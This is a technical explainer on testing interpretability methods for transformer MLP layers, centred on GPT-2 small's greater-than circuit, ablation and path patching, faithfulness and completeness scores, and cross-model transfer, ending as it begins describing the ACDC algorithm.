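# Evaluating interpretability methods for MLP layers on small-model circuit tasks

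## What an MLP layer does, and what counts as a circuit

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to come next. Between input and output, attention layers move information from one token position to another, and MLP layers (short for "multilayer perceptron", and often called "feed-forward layers") transform the information at each position separately. The MLP layers make up the larger part of the model. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports about 8*d*² weights in each MLP layer and 4*d*² in each attention layer, where *d* is the length of the vectors that pass through the model.

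Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the procedure a trained network runs by studying its weights and internal values. Its early successes with language models came mostly from studying attention. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied models without MLP layers, partly because they had made so little headway with those layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their explanation consists of 26 attention heads and doesn't account for the MLP layers, although the model could not do the task once they removed every MLP layer after the first. Researchers therefore test methods for MLP layers on small models and narrow tasks, where they already know part of the answer.

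### GPT-2 small as a sum

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which run in parallel, and then one MLP layer, so the whole model has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. At every token position the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a vector that stands for the token and its position, and each head and MLP layer adds its output to it. For layer *l*, leaving out constant terms:

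$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + \sum_{h=1}^{12} a^{(l,h)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here *a* is the output of one head and *m* is the output of the MLP layer. After all 12 layers, the residual stream is the sum of 157 vectors: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. The model rescales this sum and multiplies it by the output vocabulary matrix, which holds one vector per token, to get the logits.

The sum lets us ask what each part contributed, but the parts are not independent, because every head and MLP layer takes the running total as its input. An MLP layer in the middle of the model can therefore affect the answer directly, through its own term in the sum, or indirectly, by changing what later layers compute.

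### Inside the layer

Let *x* be the residual stream at one position, after the attention heads of the same layer have added their outputs and a normalisation step has rescaled the result. The MLP layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The matrix *W*<sub>in</sub> turns the 768 numbers into 3,072. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each of these separately, leaving large positive values almost unchanged and turning negative ones into zero or close to it. *W*<sub>out</sub> turns the result back into 768 numbers. Each of the 3,072 units in the middle is a neuron, and GPT-2 small has 36,864 in all, or 48 for every number in the residual stream.

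The same formula, regrouped by neuron, is the form that matters for interpretation. Write *k<sub>i</sub>* for row *i* of *W*<sub>in</sub> and *v<sub>i</sub>* for column *i* of *W*<sub>out</sub>. Then

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} \sigma(k_i \cdot x + b_i)\,v_i + b_{\text{out}}$$

Every neuron contributes its activation, a single number that depends on the input, times an output vector that training has fixed for good. If σ simply sets negative numbers to zero, a neuron for which *k<sub>i</sub>* · *x* + *b<sub>i</sub>* equals 2 adds twice its output vector to the stream, and on a prompt where the same expression equals −1 it adds nothing. The input can scale a neuron's output vector but cannot turn it in a new direction, except that a slightly negative activation, which GPT-2's version of σ allows, flips its sign. (Usage varies. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature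 Circuits*, use "neuron" for any single coordinate of an internal vector, including the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which no nonlinearity has touched.)

Geva and colleagues proposed reading this sum as a memory. The vector *k<sub>i</sub>* is a key that detects some pattern in the text so far. The vector *v<sub>i</sub>* is the value stored under that key, and it raises the scores of tokens likely to follow the pattern. To test the keys, they took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, drew 160 neurons at random, and collected the 25 text prefixes in the training data that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word. In higher layers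 they were more often about topic, such as television shows.

The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each *v<sub>i</sub>* by the output vocabulary matrix and checked whether the token it raised most was the one that came next in the neuron's strongest example. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5 per cent, which is low but far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the token that the whole layer raised most was not the top token of any single neuron in it. The key-value reading is algebraically exact, but it only begins to explain what a layer does on a given prompt. The annotators saw each neuron's strongest examples, while a layer's output is a sum over hundreds of neurons, many of them presumably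 only weakly active.

### Why attention heads came first

An attention head has a visible pattern of weights over the earlier tokens, which shows where the head takes its information from. Wang and colleagues saw that the heads that supply the name "Mary" put an average weight of 0.59 on that name, and they based their hypothesis about those heads on that observation. An MLP layer has no such pattern. It works on one position at a time, and any information it uses from earlier tokens is already in the residual stream, mixed with everything else.

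Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, as the average of 3.6 patterns per neuron suggests. One neuron in the fifth layer of Geva's model reacted to text ending in the word "press", as in an instruction to press a button, and also to text about the news media. When such a neuron is active, we can't tell from that alone which of its meanings applies.

A concept may also be spread thinly over many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) argue in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this blocks fine-grained analysis. Interpretable directions in the residual stream tend to be combinations of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so following one concept through one MLP layer can mean following thousands of small effects. The nonlinearity also ties each finding to the prompt that produced it. For example, a signal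 for Polish surnames entering the layer might activate some concept in the output on one prompt but have no effect on another, where the neurons in between are at different points on their activation functions. Testing that signal on a single prompt also doesn't show whether English surnames would activate the concept just as well.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem with neurons is. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned units, or features, each meant to represent one concept. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) found that neurons and these features scored in a similar range on a standard set of interpretability tests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports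 that about a hundred neurons can be enough to control a model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

### Components, connections and circuits

A component is any part of the model that an explanation treats as one unit, such as a head, a whole MLP layer, a single neuron or a learned feature. A connection is a route by which one component's output enters another's input. Because everything goes through the residual stream, every component is connected to every component in later layers, but nearly all of these connections are irrelevant to any particular task. A circuit is a claim about which connections are relevant. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges, and define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Many papers also count the same component at two token positions as two nodes. By that count, the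 26 heads in the circuit for the Mary-and-John task make up 1.1 per cent of all head-position pairs.

To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its output during a run, and check whether the model's answer changes. The three common kinds of ablation differ in what they replace the output with.

- **Zero ablation** puts in zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may have come to rely on the component's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
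- **Mean ablation** puts in the component's average over a reference set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is common to all of it, so the choice of set decides what the ablation takes away. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because in their ordinary sentences one name always appears twice, and an average over those would have kept that clue.
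- **Resampling ablation** puts in the component's output on one other prompt.

Even a good average can be a value that the model never produces. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of outputs that lie on a circle, whose mean is the centre, where no real output lies. Resampling avoids this by using a real output from another prompt, but it also brings in that prompt's content. For example, replacing a component's output on "The capital city of France is" with its output on the same sentence about Italy may push the model towards "Rome" as well as weakening "Paris". The choice between these methods can change which of two circuits scores higher.

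All three can also act on a single connection. Path patching separates a component's direct effects from its indirect ones by replacing its output along one route, such as from an MLP layer straight to the logits, and leaving what other components receive from it unchanged.

Direct logit attribution takes less compute and involves no intervention. It multiplies a component's output by the output vocabulary matrix to show which tokens that output raises or lowers; some papers call this the logit lens. A single neuron's contribution to the logit of token *t* is its activation times *u<sub>t</sub>* · *v<sub>i</sub>*, where *u<sub>t</sub>* is the token's vector in the matrix, apart from the rescaling at the end of the model. The product *u<sub>t</sub>* · *v<sub>i</sub>* depends only on the weights, so a researcher can tabulate it for every neuron and token without running the model. But the method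 misses any effect a component has through later layers, and Rai and colleagues warn that its results are correlational. It is least reliable early in the model, where outputs may not yet be in a form that the vocabulary matrix can decode. In BLOOM, the top token in more than half of the early layers was often the input token.

### Scoring a circuit

Two numbers have become the usual test of a finished circuit. Let *m* be any measure of how well the model does the task, averaged over prompts, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Write *m*(*M*) for the full model, *m*(*C*) for the model with everything outside circuit *C* ablated, *m*(*M* ∖ *C*) for the model with the circuit itself ablated, and *m*(∅) for the model with everything ablated. In the form that Arora and colleagues set out, following Marks and colleagues:

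$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour the circuit can produce alone, and completeness measures how much remains when the circuit is removed. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so lower completeness scores are better, despite the name.

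In an invented example, the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.3 and the model without the circuit 1.9. Faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. Completeness is (1.9 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.4. The circuit reproduces most of the behaviour, yet two-fifths remains when the circuit is removed, so something outside it can produce part of the same behaviour. Subtracting *m*(∅) matters because mean ablation leaves general information about the task in place. Without the subtraction, a circuit with no components would have a faithfulness of 0.5 / 4.0, or 12.5 per cent. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the heads of this kind that Wang and colleagues found.

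A toy case from the same paper shows why a second number is needed. In it, a model contains two identical sub-circuits, and either one is enough to produce the right answer. A researcher who finds only one gets a faithfulness of 1 despite missing half the mechanism. Completeness is also 1, its worst value, because the other sub-circuit still produces the right answer on its own. Something similar happened in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that supply the name, the score fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over.

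Wang and colleagues' own completeness test was stricter than the later formula. It requires the circuit and the full model to score similarly when the same set of components is removed from both, for every set within the circuit. The later formula covers only the case where the whole circuit is removed. Their circuit held up on sets they picked at random or by type of head, but when they searched for the worst set, the gap reached up to 87 per cent of the model's original score. A completeness near 0 in a recent paper is therefore weaker evidence that a circuit is complete than the word suggests.

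Making a circuit easier to read tends to lower both scores. For a case study of verb agreement, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including a component until few enough remained to label by hand. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

### Where, what and how

Methods for MLP layers answer different questions, and papers do not always specify which. Ablation and path patching are designed to find where the computation happens. In the Mary-and-John task, for example, Wang and colleagues could remove any one MLP layer except the first without hurting performance much, so the first layer does something important, but removing it doesn't reveal what.

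Describing what an MLP layer computes means relating its inputs to its outputs. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied a task in which GPT-2 small must name an end year later than a start year. Using direct logit attribution, they found that two of the late MLP layers raise the logits of years after the start year. They investigated separately how the layers do this, which was harder and involved working out which neurons react to which start years and how the neurons' output vectors add up. Transcoders, which are substitute layers trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output, are also meant to explain how a layer produces its output, but they may reach the same output through a different computation.

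Faithfulness and completeness mainly test whether a circuit correctly locates a computation. A circuit that includes an entire MLP layer as one node can get perfect scores, 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, even if none of the layer's 3,072 neurons has been explained.

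## Choosing the task, the prompts and the score

The strength of a good score as evidence depends largely on the task. The model has to perform the task reliably, because there may be no circuit behind a task it fails at, and the MLP layers have to do a substantial part of the computation. It also helps if the output has enough possible answers for a component's contribution to form a recognisable pattern across them, which a choice between two words doesn't allow. Finally, resampling ablation and path patching need an altered version of each prompt that differs by a word or so and leads to a different answer.

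For a new task, Hanna and colleagues recommend that right and wrong answers form clearly separate sets and that the model be able to answer with a single token. The prompt should lead the model to put as much probability as possible on answers that belong to the task. For a study of how models recall facts, "Paris is the capital of" is a good prompt, and "Rome is the capital of" is a good altered version to pair with it. "Paris is in" is worse because it doesn't make clear which fact the model should supply.

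### Building the greater-than prompts

Hanna and colleagues built a task to these requirements using one template, as in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The sentence supplies the century, so the model only has to add two digits, and any number above 32 is a valid answer. The noun is one of 120 words for things that can last, such as "siege", "pilgrimage" and "unemployment", which the researchers found using FrameNet, a database of English word meanings. The century runs from 11 to 17 and the last two digits of the start year from 02 to 98.

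These limits come from the way GPT-2 splits text into tokens. Its tokeniser keeps frequent strings whole, so round years such as 1700 and the years of the 20th century are usually single tokens, while 1732 is split into "17" and "32". The model could answer "00" after "17", but that sequence never occurs in ordinary text, where 1700 is always one token. A low probability for "00" would reflect the tokeniser, not how the model handles numbers. Hanna and colleagues therefore excluded every single-token year. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining start year in each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer that the tokeniser allows.

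The paper isn't quite consistent about the range of years. Seven centuries with 97 start years each make 679 years at most, yet the main evaluation draws on 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899. Anyone reproducing the numbers should check the released code. The prompts also need rebuilding for each new tokeniser. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) moved the task to three newer models and had to exclude years beginning with 19 for the same reason as in GPT-2.

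### Why the altered prompt ends in 01

To make the altered prompt, Hanna and colleagues replace the last two digits of the start year with 01, which gives "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". The new prompt has the same length, differs in one token and still requires a later year, but every year from 02 upwards is now a valid answer, including years that are wrong for the original prompt. If a component that normally promotes years above 32 receives the 01 prompt instead, it also promotes 02 to 32, and the model's score on the original prompt falls.

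A random start year wouldn't work as well. If the replacement were 1780, the same component would raise only the years above 80, all of which are valid for 1732, so ablating a crucial component could leave the score unchanged or even improve it. The replacement has to be lower than the original, and 01 is the lowest option because 00 would make the start year a single token and shift every later position by one.

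This choice has drawbacks. Anything the two prompts have in common survives the ablation, so the ablation can't reveal what makes the model expect a two-digit number. The size of the effect also depends on the start year. For 1702 the altered prompt makes only one wrong answer valid, and for 1790 it makes 89 of them valid, so an average over all prompts gives more weight to later start years. Hanna and colleagues also noticed that the attention heads that read the start year attend to it rather weakly when it is 01. The altered run therefore has a weaker greater-than response as well as a different start year.

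### Probability difference and cutoff sharpness

Let YY be the last two digits of the start year and *p<sub>y</sub>* the probability that the model gives to the two-digit year *y*. Hanna and colleagues define two scores:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y \qquad \text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$$

Both scores range from −1 to 1. Suppose an invented model, given start year 32, assigns probability 0.05 to 12, 0.02 to 31, 0.10 to 33, 0.50 to 45 and 0.20 to 80. The valid years add up to 0.80 and the invalid ones to 0.07, so the probability difference is 0.73. The cutoff sharpness is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. The remaining 0.13 of the probability went to tokens that aren't two-digit years. It counts as neither valid nor invalid, but it limits how high the probability difference can go, so a model scores lower when it puts probability on such tokens.

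The purpose of cutoff sharpness is to detect a model that ignores the start year. A model that always answers 99 gets a perfect probability difference of 1 on every prompt, because 99 is later than every start year in the set. Its cutoff sharpness for start year 32 is 0, since it gives no probability to either 33 or 31. Its cutoff sharpness is above 0 only for start year 98, and the average over all start years is about 0.01.

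A model can be good at greater-than and still have a low cutoff sharpness. For start year 32, a model that spread its probability evenly over the 67 valid years would answer perfectly but score only 1/67, or 0.015. Its average over all start years would be about 0.053, mostly from late start years with few valid answers.

Other scores are possible. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, generally prefer the difference between two logits, because it may be better at revealing components that work against the right answer. They use probabilities for greater-than because a logit difference, as they define it, compares one right token with one wrong one, and this task has dozens of each. (Xu gets round this by averaging the logits of the later years and subtracting the average for the earlier ones.)

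Plain accuracy is a poor choice of score. In OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, Xu ablated the five attention heads that attended most selectively to the start year. The share of prompts with a valid top answer fell by only 0.6 percentage points, while the averaged logit difference fell by 1.98 from about 5.0. The heads clearly mattered, but the top answer's lead was large enough for it to stay on top without them.

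### What GPT-2 small does on the task

Over 10,000 prompts, Hanna and colleagues measured an average probability difference of 81.7 per cent (standard deviation 19.3) and an average cutoff sharpness of 6.0 per cent (standard deviation 7.2). The probability difference implies that invalid years received at most about 9 per cent of the probability on average. The cutoff sharpness, though small, is slightly above the 5.3 per cent that a perfect model would score if it spread its probability evenly over the valid years. The model's top answer was always valid, as were 98.6 per cent of its top five answers.

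A plot of the average probabilities, with start years on one axis and end years on the other, shows a sharp boundary between invalid and valid years. The probability also falls off 15 to 20 years after the start year, and Hanna and colleagues think this probably reflects how long wars and dynasties tend to last in the training data. An explanation of the task therefore has to account for a lower limit on the end year and a softer upper one. The main advantage of having a hundred possible answers is that the plot can show which part of this pattern a given layer or neuron contributes.

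The "greater-than" task tests a slightly narrower ability than its name suggests. GPT-2 does well on some related prompts, such as one about the price range of a luxury good, where the probability difference is at least 69 per cent. But it gives later years when it should give earlier ones, as in "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", and it makes the same mistake with dates BC. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeats 32. After a short list of random four-digit numbers from the same century, it mostly continues with a number higher than the last, and it stops doing this only when the list reaches about 20 numbers.

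So the prompts elicit a tendency to move to later numbers, which GPT-2 applies in roughly the right situations, rather than a general understanding of size. The task is still suitable for testing methods, because the behaviour is consistent and Hanna and colleagues traced it largely to the last four MLP layers. But the explanation "the model compares two numbers" probably overstates what GPT-2 does.

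### How far other tasks test MLP layers

Several other tasks come with ready-made altered prompts.

| Task | Prompt | Altered prompt | Right answer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17 | any year above 32 |
| Indirect object identification | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Mary |
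| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | the same with a woman's name | he |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | The key on the cabinet | are |

Indirect object identification, the Mary-and-John task, has the best-documented circuit, but that circuit consists of attention heads. The task is therefore more useful for checking that a method doesn't produce an elaborate MLP explanation where there is little to explain. In docstring completion, a model supplies the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The best-known circuit for this task comes from a four-layer model built without MLP layers, so it can't be used to evaluate MLP methods.

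The pronoun and agreement tasks are more promising. Tigges and colleagues describe both as dominated by MLP layers, with little activity in attention heads, although agreement needs some attention to carry the subject's number forward to the verb's position. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that 18 MLP neurons and one attention head account for the main route in Pythia 1B, one of a family of open models released in many sizes. A mechanism that small is easy to inspect, but the task has only two possible answers, so the only thing to interpret in a neuron's contribution is how far it pushes towards "is" or "are".

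A model can also favour one answer regardless of the prompt in agreement tasks, like the model that always answers 99. Early in training, the models that Yao and colleagues studied preferred the singular verb whatever the subject was, which would score about 50 per cent on a balanced set of single prompts. Yao and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model got both members of a pair right. By that standard, every model scored below 2 per cent throughout the first 512 training steps. At the end of training, Pythia 1B scored 94.8 per cent.

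Arithmetic would offer the richest outputs, but GPT-2 small can't do it. Given "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", it fails to continue with 05 and often adds one to the last number instead. Hanna and colleagues conclude that it cannot perform mathematical tasks beyond greater-than, despite its apparently rich representations of numbers. Studying arithmetic therefore requires larger models. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), for example, tests subtraction on the Llama 3 family. Larger models lack much of the convenience of a small one, so greater-than remains the best compromise among these tasks.

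### How much the choice of prompts decides

A prompt template covers only some examples of a behaviour, and a different template can produce a different circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task that differ in complexity, syntax or subject area. It takes the top 5 per cent of connections in each circuit and divides the number that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average overlaps are between 0.30 and 0.66, and some circuits fail to reproduce the behaviour on another variant's prompts.

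Part of this variation may be noise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports 75 agreement circuits from five models, found on different samples of prompts. The circuits kept about 90 per cent of the full model's accuracy on average, although their connections differed. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits from two random draws within the same band. A method is therefore not necessarily wrong if it finds different connections from those in a reference circuit, and the search should be repeated on a second sample of prompts before deciding.

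The greater-than task's single template is a weakness. Its 120 nouns vary the topic but not the sentence structure, so a neuron that responds to the phrase "lasted from the year" could be mistaken for one that compares years. An easy way to check for this is to test the neuron on the related prompts that GPT-2 handles correctly.

### Does a result from a small model carry over?

The reasons for using GPT-2 small are mainly practical. Hanna and colleagues could ablate all 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer one at a time, and their final experiments took less than 24 hours on a single GPU. Larger models may do the same task differently, which matters a great deal for claims about how language models in general compare numbers, but less for testing whether a method recovers a mechanism that other evidence supports.

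Tigges and colleagues give the most encouraging evidence that findings from small models carry over to larger ones. They followed four tasks, including greater-than, through the training of Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All but the smallest model ended up with similar performance. For indirect object identification, the procedure they found in the 160-million-parameter model also largely described the bigger models, even though individual heads changed. Circuits tended to grow with the model, and for greater-than the correlation between circuit size and model size was 0.9. But all these models belong to one family, and the detailed comparison covers only attention heads. Tigges and colleagues note that it is still poorly understood what the greater-than neurons do outside that task.

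Comparisons between model families look worse. Xu tested the greater-than task on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses only about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. All three gave a valid top answer on 99.6 per cent of prompts. Removing the five heads that attended most selectively to the start year lowered this rate by 69 percentage points in Pythia, about 5 in OLMoE and less than one in OLMo. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered it slightly more. Equal performance is therefore poor evidence that models use the same mechanism. Some caution is warranted because Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57 per cent of indirect-object prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the detailed circuit Wang and colleagues found for that task in the same model.

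In *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), Venkatesh argues that the type of attention matters more than the size of the model. The study covers three Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and three Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion). Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80 per cent of its performance. On indirect object identification, this took two to five removals in the Pythia models and one in each Qwen model. When the task was to continue repeated random sequences, it took 22 and 28 removals in the two larger Pythia models and two to six in the Qwen models. Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their weights.

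The removals are not directly comparable, however. When heads share weights, one removal disables the whole group, which is six or seven heads in the two larger Qwen models. In those models the critical heads are also in the first layer, where damage may not be specific to the task. Xu found that removing five random heads from the first layer of OLMo 1B cut its accuracy at continuing sequences by 57.5 points on average. Venkatesh's control removed a random head from a middle layer, so it can't rule out such general damage. The two families also differ in training data and tokeniser, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Because Venkatesh's study removes only attention heads and leaves out the greater-than task, it provides no direct evidence on whether MLP mechanisms carry over.

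The work on agreement by Yao and colleagues comes closer because it follows individual neurons. In Pythia 1B, two attention heads carried the subject's number early in training, and a different head carried it later. The neurons changed much less. Of the 21 neurons that were enough for half of the effect at step 18,000, 18 were still in the corresponding set at the end of training, and by then they were passing their signal to the new head. This result shows stability during the training of one model, not across models of different sizes, but it suggests that the neurons behind a behaviour can outlast the heads that most studies of transfer have measured.

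## Finding which layers and heads are responsible

Any of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers could take part in the greater-than task. Hanna and colleagues narrowed them down by hand with path patching, starting at the output and working back towards the start year. Their circuit is now a common reference for automatic search methods.

### Patching one route at a time

Researchers number GPT-2's layers and heads from 0, so the last four MLP layers are MLPs 8 to 11, and head 9.1 is head 1 in layer 9.

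To find MLP 10's direct contribution to the answer, we run the model on the altered prompt, which contains 1701, and save MLP 10's output. Then we run it on the original prompt, which contains 1732, and put the saved output into the sum that produces the logits. Layer 11 still receives MLP 10's original output. If the probability difference falls, the direct route from MLP 10 to the logits matters. Ordinary resampling ablation would replace the output everywhere, so the fall could instead come from the change to layer 11's input.

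We measure longer routes in much the same way. To measure what the heads of layer 10 contribute through MLP 10, we recompute MLP 10 with the heads' output from the 01 prompt and everything else from the original. We pass the new result to the logits and MLP 11, the two places where MLP 10 matters, and leave the heads' direct contribution to the logits unchanged.

### From the logits back to the start year

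Hanna and colleagues first looked for components that affect the logits directly. They patched all 156 components one at a time on 490 prompts, only at the last token position, because no other position feeds directly into the prediction. The embedding at that position also contributes directly to the logits, but it contains the century and nothing about the start year. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects.

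An MLP layer can't look at earlier tokens, so other components must bring the start year to the last position. To find them, Hanna and colleagues took the four MLP layers in reverse order and patched every earlier component's routes through each:

1. MLP 11 depends mostly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10.
2. MLP 10 depends mostly on MLPs 8 and 9.
3. MLP 9 depends mostly on MLP 8 and head 9.1.
4. MLP 8 depends on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

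Several of these heads also affect the logits directly, though more weakly than the MLP layers do, so the circuit includes those routes as well. It has 11 components in total, four MLP layers and seven heads. (Some figure captions in the paper name heads 7.11 and 8.10, where the text has 7.10 and 8.11. The list above follows the text.)

At the last position, the heads attend to the start year. Direct logit attribution shows that their output raises the start year above every other token in the vocabulary. For 1732, they push the model towards "32", which is a wrong answer. The MLP layers then have to turn the signal for 32 into a preference for the numbers above it.

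Hanna and colleagues also traced where the heads get this signal. An attention head has three inputs: queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and values, which determine what it copies from there. At the start year's position, the values come mostly from MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and MLP 0 depends mainly on the token embedding. Patching the values destroyed the circuit's performance, while patching the queries and keys lowered it by 15 per cent.

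### What each MLP layer contributes

Hanna and colleagues next separated each layer's direct effect on the logits from its effect through the later MLP layers. The figures are the drops in performance when they patched only one of these two paths.

| Layer | Direct route to the logits | Routes through later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

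MLP 8 affects the output mainly by changing the input to later layers. MLP 9's direct and indirect effects are about equal, and MLP 10 affects the output mostly directly. MLP 11 can only affect the output directly because it is the last layer.

Direct logit attribution supports this division. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years above the start year. MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 of these, which may help explain why the model avoids predicting very long wars. MLP 8's output varies with the start year but doesn't raise later years over earlier ones. Direct effects alone would therefore understate the importance of MLP 8, which has the largest indirect effect in the table.

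The drops are not shares of the behaviour. The three direct drops already add up to 98 per cent without MLP 11, and patching two layers together may not have an effect equal to the sum of their separate effects.

### Testing the whole circuit

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues ran the model so that the original prompt could affect the logits only through the circuit's routes. Everything else received the 01 prompt, including the parts of each MLP layer's input that come from outside the circuit. The probability difference was 72.7 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for the full model. The circuit is therefore largely sufficient, because its routes carry enough information about the start year to produce most of the behaviour.

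The reverse test gave the circuit the 01 prompt and the rest of the model the original one. The probability difference fell to −36.6 per cent, so the model put more probability on invalid years than on valid ones. This shows that the circuit is necessary, because the rest of the model can't make up for it even with the correct start year. But the test covers the circuit only as a whole, so it doesn't show that each of the seven heads is needed.

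Zero would be the wrong baseline for judging either number. When the whole model receives the 01 prompt, it favours years soon after 01, most of which are invalid for the original prompt. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, measured a probability difference of −0.46 for GPT-2 small in this state. With that as the fully ablated score, the formulas for faithfulness and completeness give

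$$\frac{72.7 + 46}{81.7 + 46} \approx 0.93 \qquad \frac{-36.6 + 46}{81.7 + 46} \approx 0.07$$

These values are approximate because the two papers used different samples of prompts, but both are close to the ideal scores of 1 and 0.

The circuit is still not an exact copy of the model. Its cutoff sharpness is 8 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the full model, so something outside the circuit probably softens the boundary between invalid and valid years. Adding the early layers that feed the heads raised the sharpness to 10.5 per cent but left the probability difference almost unchanged, at 71.5 per cent. Hanna and colleagues would have missed these differences in sharpness if they had measured only the probability difference.

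They also tried other circuits of similar size and location. Performance was very low when a circuit shared no heads or no MLP layers with theirs, because that broke every route from the start year to the logits. Once one route was intact, each additional shared component improved performance, and MLP layers improved it most.

### Does the circuit work on other prompts?

A circuit found with a single template might be specific to that template. Hanna and colleagues therefore ran the same circuit, with everything else ablated, on three other kinds of prompt that call for a larger number.

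| Prompt | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | 98.8% |
| The price of that gem ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17 | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | 67.8% |

On the list of numbers, path patching showed that MLP 8 also depended on MLP 7, which depended on heads 6.1 and 7.11. Adding these three components raised recovery to 90.3 per cent. The model seems to reuse the whole year circuit here and extend it, so the circuit is not specific to the original sentence, but it is also not complete for every greater-than prompt.

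The circuit also runs on some prompts where GPT-2 wrongly gives a later year, such as those about the start of a war that ended in 1732 or about dates BC. Hanna and colleagues found that it accounts for over 90 per cent of the behaviour in these cases, and that patching its components improved the answers. Conversely, the circuit could produce a valid answer for the prompt "1732 is smaller than 17", but GPT-2 uses a different set of heads and MLP layers.

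Because of these failures, the circuit explains only how the model favours later years once the mechanism is active, not what activates it. Hanna and colleagues leave that question open, along with whether the MLP layers use some general representation of numbers or a lookup table with a memorised set of later years for each start year. The tests above can't distinguish between these two possibilities because they only locate the computation.

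### ACDC: removing connections one by one

The manual search took many rounds of patching and a judgement in each about which effects were large enough to follow. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned it into an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts from the full graph of heads and MLP layers and goes through the components from the output back to the input. At each component it does the following for every incoming connection:

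1. It replaces what the connection carries with the value from the altered prompt.
2. It measures how far the model's output has moved from that of the full model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, it removes the connection for good. Otherwise it restores the connection.

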